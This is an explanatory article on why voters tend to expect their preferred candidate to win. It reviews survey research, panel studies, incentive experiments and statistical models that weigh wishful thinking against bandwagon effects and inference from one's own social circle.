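# Wishful thinking in election forecasting: voter preferences and voter expectations

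## Who voters want and who they expect to win

Pre-election surveys regularly find that people expect the side they support to win. In February 2026, nine months before the midterm elections to the US Congress, YouGov (2026) found that 84 percent of Democrats thought Democrats were most likely to win the most votes, while 69 percent of Republicans thought Republicans were. Both groups had access to the same published polls. At most 31 percent of Republicans can have thought a Democratic win most likely, so the two groups differed by at least 53 points in how often they expected one.

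Pollsters can ask people whom they will vote for (the intention question) or who they think will win, regardless of preference (the expectation question). The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,730 adult citizens an expectation question in the February poll. The preference-expectation link is the observed tendency of people to expect their preferred candidate to win. The term doesn't imply a cause, but researchers often name the pattern after one suspected cause. *Wishful thinking in the 2020 U.S. presidential election* (2026), for instance, treats the match between preferences and expectations as a sign of wishful thinking, which strictly means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. A Democrat who expected a Democratic win in February 2026 may have been doing that, or may simply have read the polls, since Democrats led by 44 to 38 percent among registered voters on YouGov's intention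 question.

Republicans who identified with Donald Trump's MAGA movement were more likely than other Republicans to expect their party to win the most votes (80 percent versus 44 percent). Telling people to set their wishes aside seems to help little. In a poll released the same week, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters who would win "regardless of who you want to win". Over 70 percent of each party's voters still picked their own side for the House of Representatives, and over 60 percent did so for the Senate.

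### The early record

The first demonstration usually cited is Hayes's *The Predictive Ability of Voters* (1936), on the 1932 presidential election. Over 90 percent of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters and over 70 percent of Herbert Hoover's expected their own candidate to win, though Roosevelt won in a landslide. Supporters of fringe candidates did not necessarily expect victory, which suggests that wanting a result is not enough to make people predict it. Hayes named two possible explanations that researchers still debate, wish-thinking and reliance on a narrow set of facts.

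In *The People's Choice* (1944; Greek edition 2025), Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet followed about 600 residents of Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 campaign between Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie, interviewing them seven times from May to November. At each interview, they asked which party the respondent thought would win, regardless of which one he or she wanted to win. Each party's supporters generally expected their own candidate to win. The correlation between voting intention and expected winner was 0.68 among the people most interested in the election and 0.59 among the less interested.

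The Erie County panel was mostly Republican, yet it expected a Democratic victory throughout. In June, before the Republican convention, only 29 percent of those with a definite expectation thought the Republicans would win. After both conventions, the figure stayed between 46 and 48 percent. So a good many Republicans expected to lose. Preferences and expectations were linked, but voters were also somewhat realistic about Roosevelt's chances. Expectations were less stable than voting intentions. About 48 percent of the panel never changed their voting intention, while only 25 percent never changed their expectation. When asked why they had changed their forecast, respondents mentioned conversations with other people slightly more often than radio and newspapers combined.

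*The Race May Be Close but My Horse Is Going to Win* (Uhlaner and Grofman, 1986) reports the same mixture in the 1980 race between Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, using the American National Election Study, a large academic survey. About 83 percent of Carter's supporters and 84 percent of Reagan's agreed that the national race would be close, but 80 percent of Carter's supporters expected Carter to win and 73 percent of Reagan's expected Reagan to win. Granberg and Brent had found that about 80 percent of supporters typically expected their own candidate to win in presidential elections from 1952 to 1980. As with Hayes's fringe candidates, the link between preference and expectation was weaker where defeat was obvious. Only 4 percent of the people who preferred the independent John Anderson thought he would win.

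### Three explanations for one pattern

Wishful thinking runs from preference to expectation: a voter wants Carter to win and therefore rates Carter's chances higher.

The second explanation, Hayes's narrow set of facts, does not require wishful thinking. People know how they will vote and have heard how some of their social circle of friends, family and colleagues plan to vote. Those people tend to be like-minded, so a voter who generalizes from them will overestimate their shared favorite's chances. Psychologists describe a related false consensus effect, in which people who hold a preference tend to think it is more common than people who don't hold it do.

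The bandwagon effect is the reverse of wishful thinking. A voter who expects Carter to win comes to prefer him as a result.

All three can leave exactly the same mark on a survey. Suppose that 100 voters divide evenly between candidates A and B, and that 40 of the 50 on each side expect their own candidate to win. Then 80 percent of A's supporters expect A to win, which looks like wishful thinking. It is equally true that 80 percent of the people who expect A to win support A, which looks like a bandwagon. Both percentages come from the same 40 people. In symbols,

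P(expect A | prefer A) × P(prefer A) = P(prefer A | expect A) × P(expect A),

and this holds however the answers arose. Nor is there anything in the count of 40 to reveal whether those voters have friends who mostly back A. A bigger sample would pin the numbers down more precisely and would leave the ambiguity where it was.

*Expectations and Preferences in Presidential Nominating Campaigns* (Bartels 1985) reports that in early 1980, 63 percent of Democrats and independents who expected Carter to win the Democratic nomination also wanted him to win it, compared with 7 percent of those who did not expect him to win. Bartels thought these figures were strikingly consistent with a bandwagon, but they are just as consistent with what he called projection, the influence of preferences on expectations.

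To separate the two, Bartels wrote one equation for preferences and another for expectations. Each included the other variable, along with some factors that appeared only in that equation. Opinions about the candidates' leadership or Carter's handling of the Iran crisis could affect whom a voter wanted, while exposure to the news, schooling, sex and race could affect whom a voter expected to win. If views on Iran cannot directly change a person's forecast, any relation between those views and the forecast must come through preference, and its size shows how strongly preference affects the forecast.

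On these assumptions, a one-point rise in an undecided Democrat's probability of preferring Carter raised the probability of expecting his nomination by about 0.66 points. The reverse, or bandwagon, effect of expectation on preference was about 0.38 points. The bandwagon effect was stronger among Republicans. George Bush had just won the Iowa caucuses, and a one-point rise in the probability of expecting his nomination raised the probability of preferring him by about 1.18 points. By April, when both nominations were practically decided, the bandwagon effect had almost disappeared in both parties, but projection persisted.

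Bartels then repeated the early-1980 analysis, this time assuming no projection. The estimated bandwagon effect was twice as large for Republicans and seven times as large for Democrats. His own method also rests on assumptions, and he conceded that the choice of variables was partly guesswork. The exclusion fails if the same news reports shaped both a voter's view of Iran and that voter's forecast. Projection includes both wishing and generalizing from oneself, so the estimates bear on the direction of influence but cannot distinguish Hayes's two explanations.

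Researchers can also interview the same people repeatedly to see whether the preference or the expectation came first. Lazarsfeld and colleagues took the panel members who had no voting intention in May and sorted them by the party they then expected to win. By October, those who had made up their minds tended to favor the side they had earlier expected to win, and all 21 possible comparisons between pairs of interviews gave the same result. One respondent admitted to going along with the crowd to vote for the winner. Lazarsfeld and colleagues concluded that the bandwagon effect was real, but they also saw that some people might have nearly decided in May and felt safer predicting a winner than stating a preference. In the preface to the second edition, they add that undecided people's forecasts usually matched the ones prevalent around them. This makes the result harder to interpret, because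 neighbors could have influenced both the forecast in May and the vote in the autumn.

A later paper, *Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, compares wishful thinking with two other explanations for the link between preferences and expectations. Expectations may influence preferences, or the association may be spurious. The paper reports four rounds of questions put to uncommitted young voters in the month before the election.

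### The link in percent chances

Most of these surveys asked respondents only to name the candidate they expected to win, so someone who thought Obama had a 51 percent chance and someone who thought he had a 99 percent chance would both answer "Obama". Delavande and Manski (2011), in *Candidate Preferences and Expectations of Election Outcomes*, asked respondents for each candidate's chances. They used the American Life Panel, which the research organization RAND runs over the internet, and surveyed the same people seven times before the 2008 presidential election and three times before the 2010 elections for governor and senator in twelve states.

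Respondents gave the percent chance that Barack Obama, John McCain or someone else would win, with answers adding up to 100. They also gave the percent chance that they would vote for each candidate if they voted. This second number is used to measure how strongly a person prefers a candidate. In 2010, it had a correlation of 0.86 with the gap in warmth that respondents reported toward the two candidates.

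In mid-September 2008, among 1,488 respondents, people with no chance of voting for Obama gave him a 40 percent chance of winning on average. People certain to vote for him gave him 65. Two years later, 1,215 respondents judging the races for governor produced averages of 32 and 63. The full set of averages, in percent, from Delavande and Manski:

| Own chance of voting Democratic | Obama wins, 2008 | Democrat wins governorship, twelve states, 2010 | Jerry Brown wins, California governor, 2010 | Barbara Boxer wins, California senator, 2010 |
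|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 32 | 37 | 44 |
| 25 | 43 | 37 | 40 | 48 |
| 50 | 51 | 48 | 47 | 55 |
| 75 | 61 | 59 | 54 | 62 |
| 100 | 65 | 63 | 59 | 65 |

The journal version, *Candidate preferences and expectations of election outcomes* (2012), likewise puts the usual gap between committed supporters of opposing candidates at 20 to 30 percent.

The 2008 gap between the two camps could reflect a disagreement of only two or three points of the vote, because in a close race a small difference in the expected vote makes a large difference in the percent chance of winning. Suppose two people each expect their guess at a candidate's share of the vote to miss by around four points (one standard deviation, on a bell curve). If one guesses 49 percent and the other 51.5, they would give the candidate about a 40 and a 65 percent chance of winning, respectively.

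The link between preference and expectation persisted as the campaign supplied more information. In mid-September, the median chance given to an Obama win was 45 percent among people with no chance of voting for him and 60 percent among people certain to. By the end of October, after the polls had moved toward Obama, the medians were 50 and 80 percent. Both groups had raised their estimates, but his committed supporters had raised theirs much more. The membership of the two groups had changed somewhat, so the comparison is slightly inexact. Still, at least half of the people who had ruled out voting for Obama now gave him an even chance or better. The two groups' expectations can therefore differ widely even when one group has largely stopped expecting its candidate to win.

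Delavande and Manski found the pattern in men and women, whites and non-whites, and people with more and less schooling. They fitted a curve to each group, with a slope that would be zero if preference and expectation were unrelated. In 2008 the slope was 1.16 for women and 0.97 for men, and the men's slope corresponds to a rise in expectation from about 41 to 65 percent across the range of preference. They describe the slopes as similar in magnitude, which is fair for sex but less so for schooling, where the 2008 slope was 1.57 for people with no more than twelve years and 0.75 for people with sixteen or more. In the 2010 races for governor, the schooling slopes were closer, at 1.60 and 1.18. Northwestern University's press release, *Voters overrate favorite candidates* (2012), describes the effect as equally strong among white and black respondents. The 2010 slopes for whites and non-whites,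 1.39 and 1.40, fit that description better than the 2008 slopes, 1.02 and 1.52.

In repeated interviews, people's expectations changed along with their preferences. When a person's stated chance of voting Democratic rose by one point between interviews, their stated chance of a Democratic win rose by an average of 0.26 points in 2008, and by 0.19 and 0.27 points in the two sets of 2010 races. The rate was similar across people in 2008, with expectations rising 25 points over 100 points of preference. Because the link also appears within the same person, fixed differences between Democrats and Republicans, such as lifelong optimism, cannot fully explain it. But both answers changed over the same interval, so it is unknown which changed first. A voter may have warmed to Obama and then come to think him more likely to win, or the reverse. A good debate could also have changed both at once.

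The panel also did not represent the electorate. In 2008 its respondents were 89 percent non-Hispanic white and 57 percent female, 45 percent had at least sixteen years of education, and most had been recruited from an earlier consumer survey. Because the slopes varied with education, a representative sample might well have produced a different average gap, but the sampling is unlikely to have created the link in group after group.

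Delavande and Manski had expected widely reported polls to keep people's forecasts close together, but instead described Americans who "inhabit disparate perceptual worlds, each to their own liking". The last phrase sounds like wishful thinking, but they classify the result as false consensus, which describes a pattern and not its cause, and say they have no new ideas to offer about the psychology behind it.

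## The case that preference shapes expectation

Granberg and Brent's figure of 80 percent, from the presidential elections of 1952 to 1980, shows that preference and expectation are linked, but not why. In the same 1983 study, they therefore checked whether the link disappeared in any group of voters. If ignorance caused the link, it should have been weakest among the people who followed the campaign most closely.

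According to Uhlaner and Grofman's summary of Granberg and Brent's results, the link between preference and expectation was a little weaker among better-educated voters, but a little stronger among people who were more interested in the election, cared more about the outcome, identified more strongly with a party or felt more warmly toward their candidate. The stronger link among involved voters is what we would expect from wishful thinking. Interested voters have more information, which should bring the two camps' forecasts closer together, but they also have stronger wishes, which should push the forecasts apart. The differences were slight, however, and Granberg and Brent took them mainly as a sign of how widespread the link was. Committed partisans may also have more like-minded friends, which could explain a stronger link among them.

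Granberg and Brent offered three psychological mechanisms. The first comes from balance theory, which holds that people try to keep their attitudes consistent. A voter who thinks well of both Carter and the American public will be uncomfortable believing that the public is about to reject him, and can avoid the discomfort by predicting a win. They also suggested that people generally dwell on the positive, and that people learn to sound optimistic because others like optimists. Someone who sounds optimistic for this last reason may not believe their own forecast.

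Uhlaner and Grofman objected that none of these mechanisms explains why the link should vary with a candidate's real strength from state to state. Granberg and Brent had looked at people's forecasts for their own states but had not compared them with the state results. The comparison matters because a candidate's supporters tend to live where the candidate does well. Suppose two states have 100 voters each, and Carter beats Reagan 60 to 40 in one and loses 40 to 60 in the other. If everyone forecasts their own state correctly, 60 percent of Carter's supporters and 40 percent of Reagan's will expect Carter to carry their state, which is a 20-point gap produced without any bias.

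Uhlaner and Grofman compared forecasts across states, using people who said they had voted in 1980, and found that forecasts followed local conditions. In states where the final margin was under ten points, 20 percent of Carter's supporters expected Reagan to win the state, compared with 45 percent in states Reagan won by more than ten points. But preference and expectation were still linked. In those same Reagan states, almost half of Carter's supporters thought Carter would win the state, compared with 13 percent of Reagan's supporters. Because both groups lived in similar places, location can't explain much of that gap. National forecasts varied less with local conditions than state forecasts did. The share of Carter's supporters who expected Reagan to win the country was 11 percent in the close states and about 17 percent in the Reagan states, a difference that was not statistically significant.

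Uhlaner and Grofman suspected that voters generalize from the people they meet. They had no data on respondents' friends, so they grouped respondents by congressional district and compared the share who expected Carter to win with Carter's share of the district's votes for him and Reagan. For each additional point of vote share, the proportion expecting Carter to win rose by about 0.7 points in national forecasts and 1.2 points in state forecasts. But wishful thinking and generalizing from acquaintances both predict a slope of one. The share expecting Carter to win will equal the share supporting him if all voters expect their own favorite to win, or if all voters talk only to people who agree with them. Uhlaner and Grofman acknowledged that the two cases are mathematically identical.

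They also suggested that supporters of different candidates might expect different results because they disagree about how the world works, and so about what will happen before election day. In early 1984, a Reagan supporter might have expected the government's policy in Central America to succeed and win votes, while a supporter of Walter Mondale, the Democratic challenger, might have expected it to fail disastrously and lose votes. Each would then expect their own candidate to do well because of their views on foreign policy, rather than because of their hopes or their friends.

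### Stronger feelings and stronger expectations

If preferences shape expectations, the link between them should strengthen as people care more about who wins. *Partisan Wishful Thinking in Polarized Times* reports that this has happened in the United States, where nine in ten voters now expect their preferred candidate to win the presidency, a sharp increase from two decades ago. The paper uses the 2016–2024 panel of the American National Election Study to argue that hostility toward the other party probably raises voters' expectations that their own candidate will win. It also uses surveys going back to 1980 to argue that growing hostility explains a sizable share of the increase.

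However, voters who care more about winning don't always expect it more. In 2012, 97 percent of Barack Obama's supporters expected him to win, compared with 78 percent of Mitt Romney's, according to Hollander's figures, cited in *Calling “Gevald”* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2024). Obama's supporters probably didn't want to win so much more than Romney's did. Hostility may also affect expectations by shaping whom people talk to, since people who dislike the other party have reason to avoid its voters and so hear less from them.

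### Money, knowledge and memory

The Israeli psychologist Elisha Babad took a more direct approach and tried to remove the bias. Giving voters facts should help if they forecast badly because they lack information, and paying them for accuracy should help if they forecast carelessly because nothing is at stake.

In *Can accurate knowledge reduce wishful thinking in voters' predictions of election outcomes?*, Babad (1995) asked about 3,000 voters to predict the results of the 1992 election. Political science students knew some of the 1988 results better than education students did, but both groups' predictions varied with their preferences. This effect was the same size whether people knew the earlier results well or badly, and it did not shrink when Babad gave some respondents part or all of the relevant 1988 results. The predictions also differed from the polls newspapers were publishing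 at the time. Babad concluded that the results fit a motivational explanation better than a purely cognitive one.

This is good evidence that ignorance of the last election doesn't cause the link, but it addresses only that kind of ignorance. A forecast for 1992 also depends on how many people have changed their minds since 1988. Two voters who know the 1988 result exactly can still disagree about that, perhaps because each relies on what friends say about the current campaign.

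In *Wishful thinking among voters*, Babad (1997) asked about 1,450 voters to predict the outcome of the two-candidate 1993 race for mayor of Jerusalem. The more strongly voters favored a candidate over the opponent, the better they expected that candidate to do. Half of the respondents were promised a substantial sum for an accurate prediction. Babad also asked what the latest polls had shown and compared the 14.7 percent who knew with everyone else.

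Both money and knowledge of the polls reduced the effect by a statistically significant amount, and in both cases the reduction was tiny. Significance only means that a difference is larger than chance would readily produce, and in a large sample a very small difference can pass that test. Suppose the two camps' average forecasts of a candidate's vote share are 20 points apart among unpaid voters and 18 points apart among paid ones. Divide 1,450 voters evenly into four groups, by camp and by payment, and let forecasts within each group have a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error of the 2-point reduction is then

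√(4 × 8² / 362.5) ≈ 0.84 points.

The reduction is statistically significant. It is about 2.4 standard errors, and a reduction that large would happen by chance fewer than two times in a hundred if money made no difference. This is evidence that incentives can affect forecasts, but 90 percent of the gap remained, so paying respondents did not make their answers unbiased.

People who got the polls wrong tended to err in their own candidate's favor, even though the polls had come out only a day or two earlier. This may be the study's most suggestive finding, because it hints at how a preference could affect a forecast. Voters may remember good news more readily than bad. But respondents who never saw a poll and guessed would probably guess in line with their own expectations, which would look the same as biased memory.

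The failure of accuracy bonuses to correct the bias is also hard to interpret. It counts against the idea that people answer carelessly or insincerely, but they could still be sincerely misinformed. A voter whose friends all support one candidate has already given an honest best guess, and a bonus provides no information about how other people will vote.

In *Voters’ wishful thinking in an unprecedented event of three national elections*, Refael Tikochinski and Babad (2023) studied three Israeli elections held within one year. They treated wishful thinking as a fast, intuitive response and tried a new kind of incentive to get people to think slowly. Their method also took account of relevant campaign information and separated wishful thinking "for self" from wishful thinking "for others". The incentive was extremely effective against wishful thinking "for self", producing realistic predictions,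 but had no effect on wishful thinking "for others". The patterns in the leading and trailing camps were consistent across all three elections.

If slowing down is enough to make people realistic, they must already have had the information they needed, which is evidence against the view that missing information explains the link between preference and expectation. The result is the best evidence in Babad's work that part of the bias lies in how people think, but it is an exception. The Jerusalem incentive barely worked, and an electorate that has just voted and will soon vote again on much the same question has unusually good grounds for a realistic forecast.

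### Which changes first

Evidence that a bias resists correction doesn't show whether preference shapes expectation or the reverse. To find that out, researchers need to follow people whose preferences are still changing. For *Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, Krizan, Miller and Johar followed uncommitted young voters. Markman's *Does wanting to vote for a candidate affect whether you think they'll win?* describes the procedure. In each of the four weeks before the election, participants rated which candidate they leaned toward and which was likely to win, both on a scale from 1 (strongly toward Obama) to 7 (strongly toward McCain). The researchers varied the order of the questions.

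The reasoning can be put in two equations, leaving out constants. Let P be a person's preference and E the same person's expectation:

E next week = a × E this week + b × P this week

P next week = c × P this week + d × E this week

Someone who expects Obama to win this week will probably expect it next week too, and the first term accounts for that. The coefficient b then measures wishful thinking by showing whether people who lean toward Obama this week become more likely to expect him to win than others who started with the same expectation. The coefficient d measures the bandwagon effect in the same way.

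Krizan and colleagues found that earlier preferences predicted later expectations, while earlier expectations did not predict later preferences. The relation was stronger among people who identified more with their party. It also held after the researchers controlled for how popular participants thought the candidates were in general, which makes it harder to argue that participants were only inferring public opinion from their own side.

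A third factor could still produce the pattern if it affected preferences sooner than expectations. A voter might warm to Obama during a debate, learn over the following days that coworkers had done the same, and only then raise their estimate of his chances. The preference would have changed first without causing the change in expectation. The control for perceived popularity accounts for part of this possibility, but only to the extent that participants' ratings captured what they had learned. Lasting differences between people are another difficulty. If strong Democrats are always more confident of winning than other people, their expectations may drop after a bad week and then drift back up, and the drift will look as if this week's preference caused it. Weekly interviews could also miss a bandwagon effect that happened within a few days.

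The absence of a bandwagon effect seems to conflict with Bartels, who found a large one in the 1980 primaries. His estimates for the four contests he studied are below. Each shows how many points an undecided voter's preference or expectation, measured as a probability, changes in response to a one-point change in the other.

| Survey, 1980 | Candidate | Preference on expectation | Expectation on preference |
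|---|---|---|---|
| January–February, Democrats | Carter | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| January–February, Republicans | Bush | 0.63 | 1.18 |
| April, Democrats | Carter | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| April, Republicans | Reagan | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Bartels found that the bandwagon effect was strongest where the nomination was most in doubt. Bush was also less familiar to voters than Carter, and views on the economy or taxes explained little about who supported him. When people know little about a candidate, they may have little besides news that he is winning to judge him by. Bush gained more than 20 points in the polls in the ten days after the Iowa caucuses, and Bartels estimated that even Carter could have gained four to seven points in a single week from his victories.

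By October 2008, voters had been hearing about Obama and McCain for most of a year. In that respect the contest was more like the primaries in April than in January, and both studies suggest that preferences would influence expectations, while expectations would have little influence on preferences. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither gives reason to rule out bandwagon effects when candidates are new.

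A German study, *Wishful thinking in response to events* (Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), challenges the wishful-thinking view in another way. It distinguishes static wishful thinking, a gap between partisans' expectations at one moment, from dynamic wishful thinking, in which the gap widens as each side interprets new evidence to suit itself. The researchers asked 2,019 people which parties would form the next government, both shortly before and shortly after the 2021 federal election, which ruled out some coalitions but left several possible. Dynamic wishful thinking should have moved the expectations of each party's supporters and opponents further apart. Instead, for every party, the two groups moved closer together or shifted by about the same amount.

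Yet a partisan gap remained after the election, when people still thought that parties they liked were more likely to enter government. This is hard for the other side of the debate to explain, because the votes had been counted and people could no longer be wrong about the coalition because they had misjudged how strangers would vote. The gap may reflect wishful thinking, or people may have started out with different ideas about which parties could work together.

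### Belief or partisan talk

All of this assumes that people believe the forecasts they give. A 2024 Hoover Institution essay describes how survey answers can be a kind of cheerleading, in which people say something that supports their party instead of what they think, because they have nothing at stake. The essay is about how people rate the parties, but they can cheer at least as easily by predicting that their party will win.

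The Jerusalem experiment is some evidence that people are not only cheering for their side when they predict a win. Most of the effect remained once money was at stake, which gave anyone who was only cheering good reason to stop. In the 2008 study, changes in expectations also predicted how disappointed people were with the result, even among people with similar preferences. This suggests that the expectations were real, since it is hard to be let down by a loss if one never expected to win.

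The experiments by Yechiam and Zeif show how people forecast elections when they are speaking openly as partisans. The paper's title comes from a Yiddish cry of alarm that Israelis use for campaign messages warning supporters of imminent defeat. On election day in April 2019, for example, Benjamin Netanyahu released a video saying that his party would lose unless more of its voters turned out. Yechiam and Zeif tested whether ordinary voters also give such warnings.

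In most of their studies, Americans recruited online chose between two colors, knowing that they would vote again three days later and earn a dollar if they then picked the more popular one. After the first vote, they could message a few people who had made the same choice, asking them to vote for that color again and filling in the percentage they believed it would get. By default, these forecasts were optimistic. In one study, participants knew that an earlier vote had split about evenly, but the average forecast was 62 percent and only 4 percent of senders predicted a loss.

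Another group in that study completed a different sentence, which stated that if the recipient did not help, the color's share "will go down to" some figure. The average forecast fell to 38 percent, and 84 percent of senders predicted a loss. One vote in a group of about 100 changes the share by roughly a point, so the recipient's behavior can't explain the 24-point drop. A follow-up with 400 people tested the two parts of the sentence separately. The average forecast was 61 percent with neutral wording, 55 percent when the sentence included only the recipient's failure to help, and 43 percent when it included only the statement that the share would go down.

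When a few words change a forecast this much, it is a poor guide to what the forecaster believes. But the senders were trying to persuade, and a dollar depended on the majority, while they earned nothing for accuracy. The wording "will go down to" can also lead people to name a low point instead of their best guess. Someone answering an anonymous survey has no one to rally, so these experiments make cheerleading plausible but don't show that it produced the answers in the election studies.

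The last experiment dropped the dollar and replaced the colors with an imagined election between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. With neutral wording, people told fellow supporters that their candidate would get an average of 65 percent of the vote. When people could choose between saying that the share would "go up to" or "go down to" a figure, the average was 48 percent. Only 28 percent chose "go down to", and even those who chose "go up to" gave an average of 49 percent.

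## The case that voters infer the result from what they know

Two voters can disagree about who is likely to win even if neither lets hope affect the forecast, because they have different evidence, including their own votes.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made this argument against the usual interpretation of the false consensus effect. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, had asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "Repent!" By Dawes's figures, those who agreed guessed that about 62 percent of students would agree, while those who refused guessed 29 percent. The two groups can't both be right, and Ross and colleagues called the pattern an egocentric bias.

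Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, restates a reply he first published in 1989. Suppose two people each draw one chip from a bag of blue and red chips, and one gets blue and the other red. Their best guesses about the mix of colors in the bag should now differ. If a single chip should not change a guess, neither should the next, and someone could draw 100,000 chips without learning anything. A student's own decision about the sign is also a sample of one, so it should affect the student's guess about what other students would decide.

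How far one chip should move a person's guess depends on what they believed beforehand. Bayesian reasoning means revising a belief in proportion to the evidence. If every mix of chips seemed equally likely before the draw, the best guess for the share of blue chips is two thirds after drawing a blue chip and one third after drawing a red one. The difference is 33 points, the same as between the two groups of Stanford students.

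Voters start with a better idea of the answer, because the main candidates in a big election usually get about half the vote each. Suppose a voter expects a candidate to get 50 percent, give or take 5 points (one standard deviation). The voter's own support should raise that guess to only 50.5 percent, and the candidate's chance of winning to about 54 percent. A voter on the other side who reasons the same way would put that chance at about 46 percent. This 8-point gap is much smaller than the 20 to 30 points that Delavande and Manski found between committed supporters. But most surveys ask only who will win, and if these voters had no other evidence, they would all name their own candidate despite being only 54 percent sure.

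Dawes also worked through a tiny example. Three people answer two yes-or-no questions. One person says yes to the first question and two people say yes to the second. Someone who knows these totals, but not which question is which, says yes to one of them. It is then twice as likely to be the popular question, so the best guess for its share of yes answers is

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9.

After a no, the best guess is 4/9. These guesses have an average squared error of 2/81, compared with 1/36 for always guessing one half. Dawes's colleagues accepted the result but attributed it to the small size of the group, in which each answer is a third of the total. He replied that a person's own answer is informative about a large group too. In a study he ran with Mulford, Oregon students guessed how most Berkeley students had answered a personality test. They were quite accurate when they guessed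 that the majority agreed with them, but had no accuracy when they guessed that it didn't.

Dawes accepted that people can give their own response too much weight, particularly compared with someone else's, and he called a consensus effect "truly false" when they do. Krueger and Clement (1994) found this effect in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*. In one experiment, 122 students estimated how many adults would agree with each of 40 personality statements. Their errors leaned toward their own answers, and this bias did not shrink significantly when the researchers warned them about it, showed them the true percentage after each guess, or did both. In another experiment, the bias persisted even when participants learned that 20 randomly chosen people had all given the same answer. Krueger and Clement attribute the bias to a fairly automatic habit of treating oneself as typical, a reasoning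 error that doesn't require anyone to want a particular answer.

### An informal poll of eleven

Granberg and Holmberg wrote in 1988 that rational voters' expectations would not be systematically related to their preferences. In *Forecasting Elections*, the economists Rothschild and Wolfers (2012) built a model in which the two are related. Each person informally polls m people, made up of themselves and m − 1 friends, relatives and coworkers, and expects whoever leads in that poll to win.

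In an even race with m = 11, your own vote is one of the eleven, so your candidate leads in your sample if at least five of your ten friends agree with you. If each friend is equally likely to support either side, the chance of that is about 62 percent (Rothschild and Wolfers give 62.6, using a normal approximation). By their figure, 62.6 percent of each candidate's supporters expect to win and 37.4 percent expect to lose, so the share expecting a given candidate to win differs by about 25 points between the two camps. This gap arises without any bias, because each person's sample includes their own vote.

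The gap persists in lopsided races. In a state that the Democrat carries by 60 to 40, about 83 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans would expect the Democrat to win. The same arithmetic can explain why supporters of minor candidates, such as John Anderson in 1980, rarely expect victory. If a candidate has 7 percent support, the chance that at least five of a supporter's ten friends also back the candidate is only about three in 10,000.

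Nobody counted friends to arrive at eleven. Rothschild and Wolfers used 11,548 answers from the American National Election Study, covering 311 state contests in presidential elections between 1952 and 2004. Respondents had said which candidate they thought would carry their state. The researchers then measured how quickly the proportion expecting a Democratic win rose with the Democrat's actual two-party vote share, v:

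P(expect Democrat) = Φ((v − 0.5) / 0.15),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When a candidate won 55 percent of a state's vote, about 63 percent of respondents had expected it. At 65 percent of the vote, the figure was about 84 percent. The 0.15 means that people behaved as if their private estimates of the vote were typically off by 15 points. A random poll of m people in a close race has a standard error of 1/(2√m), so the poll that is as inaccurate as these respondents has

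m = 1 / (4 × 0.15²) ≈ 11.

Eleven therefore measures how much people know, and they could have learned it in many ways.

The figure rises to 20 when friends tend to vote alike, because each additional friend then adds less new information. To estimate how similarly friends vote, Rothschild and Wolfers used a survey from after the 2000 election, in which respondents named up to four people they discussed politics with and said how they thought each had voted. Slightly less than half of the variation in votes was common to these circles, and dividing 11 by the remaining share gives about 20.

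This step is shaky. The respondents were guessing how their friends voted, and may have assumed too much agreement. The division also requires the share of the error in a circle's average that its members have in common, whereas the survey measures what individual votes have in common. Polling more friends averages out their individual differences, but not a lean they all share. If the votes within a circle have a correlation of 0.45, the plain average of even a huge circle is no more accurate than a random poll of about two people (1/0.45 ≈ 2.2). Respondents did much better than that, so they must have either partly corrected for their friends' leanings or known something besides how their friends would vote.

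### Private information and shared news

Rothschild and Wolfers also asked whether people were just repeating the news. If everyone in a state relied only on the same newspaper, they would all make the same forecast. If everyone relied on separate private information, forecasts would be most divided in the closest races, and the actual answers were much closer to this pattern. Only about 14 percent of the variation in what people seemed to know was common to everyone in a race. The researchers concluded that the great majority came from personal information, such as friends' voting plans or how a campaign was going locally.

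But wishful thinking also makes people disagree. If every voter in a state read the same poll showing a tie and predicted a win for their own favorite, forecasts would split evenly, and the model would count the split as private information, although the voters had none. So the 14 percent figure is a fair estimate only if wishes have little effect, and it can't be used to show that they have little effect.

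### How much of the gap the model explains

The model can be compared with the surveys it came from, but its figures are for an even race, while the survey figures for the correlation and for the proportion of voters who expect their candidate to win cover all the states.

| | Surveys | Simple model, m = 11 | Full model, m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect their own candidate to carry the state | 70.9% | 62.6% | 57.6% |
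| Correlation between intention and expectation | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Gap between the two parties' supporters | about 40 points | 25 points | 15 points |

Rothschild and Wolfers say that the full model explains about half of the 40-point gap. In an even race, the full model's 15 points are about three eighths of the gap, and the simple model's 25 points are about five eighths. The correlation of 0.42 is also slightly too high a target, because some of it comes from supporters living where their candidate does well. Either way, rational inference from a small sample can produce a substantial part of the link between voters' preferences and expectations, but it leaves a substantial part unexplained.

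Oddly, the more realistic model explains less. One reason is that your own vote is now one in 20 instead of one in 11. The other is that the calculation appears to use the similarity of friends only to measure how informative they are. It doesn't make a Democrat's friends more likely to be Democrats, which is the most obvious way like-minded circles would widen the gap.

Rothschild and Wolfers justify this for people who know which way their friends lean. Someone whose friends are usually ten points more Democratic than the state can subtract ten points and get a nearly unbiased poll. People who don't make this correction will be overconfident, even if their friends are only slightly like-minded. In the earlier example of an even race and ten friends, if each friend has a 55 percent chance of sharing your preference, the chance that at least five agree with you rises from 62 to 74 percent.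 The gap between the camps then rises from 25 to 48 points, which is more than the surveys show. Uncorrected similarity among friends could therefore account for everything the model leaves unexplained.

That error isn't wishful in the strict sense, because people who don't care who wins would make it too. An indifferent nonvoter in a heavily Republican town, for example, might expect a Republican to carry the state. But a wish could affect who corrects the error. Voters have a reason to question whether their friends are typical when most of those friends support the other side, and may not bother when most support their own. To detect this, researchers would have to compare how people treat welcome and unwelcome evidence from equally one-sided groups of friends, and a survey that records only preferences and forecasts doesn't let them do that.

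### Polls, knowledge and payment

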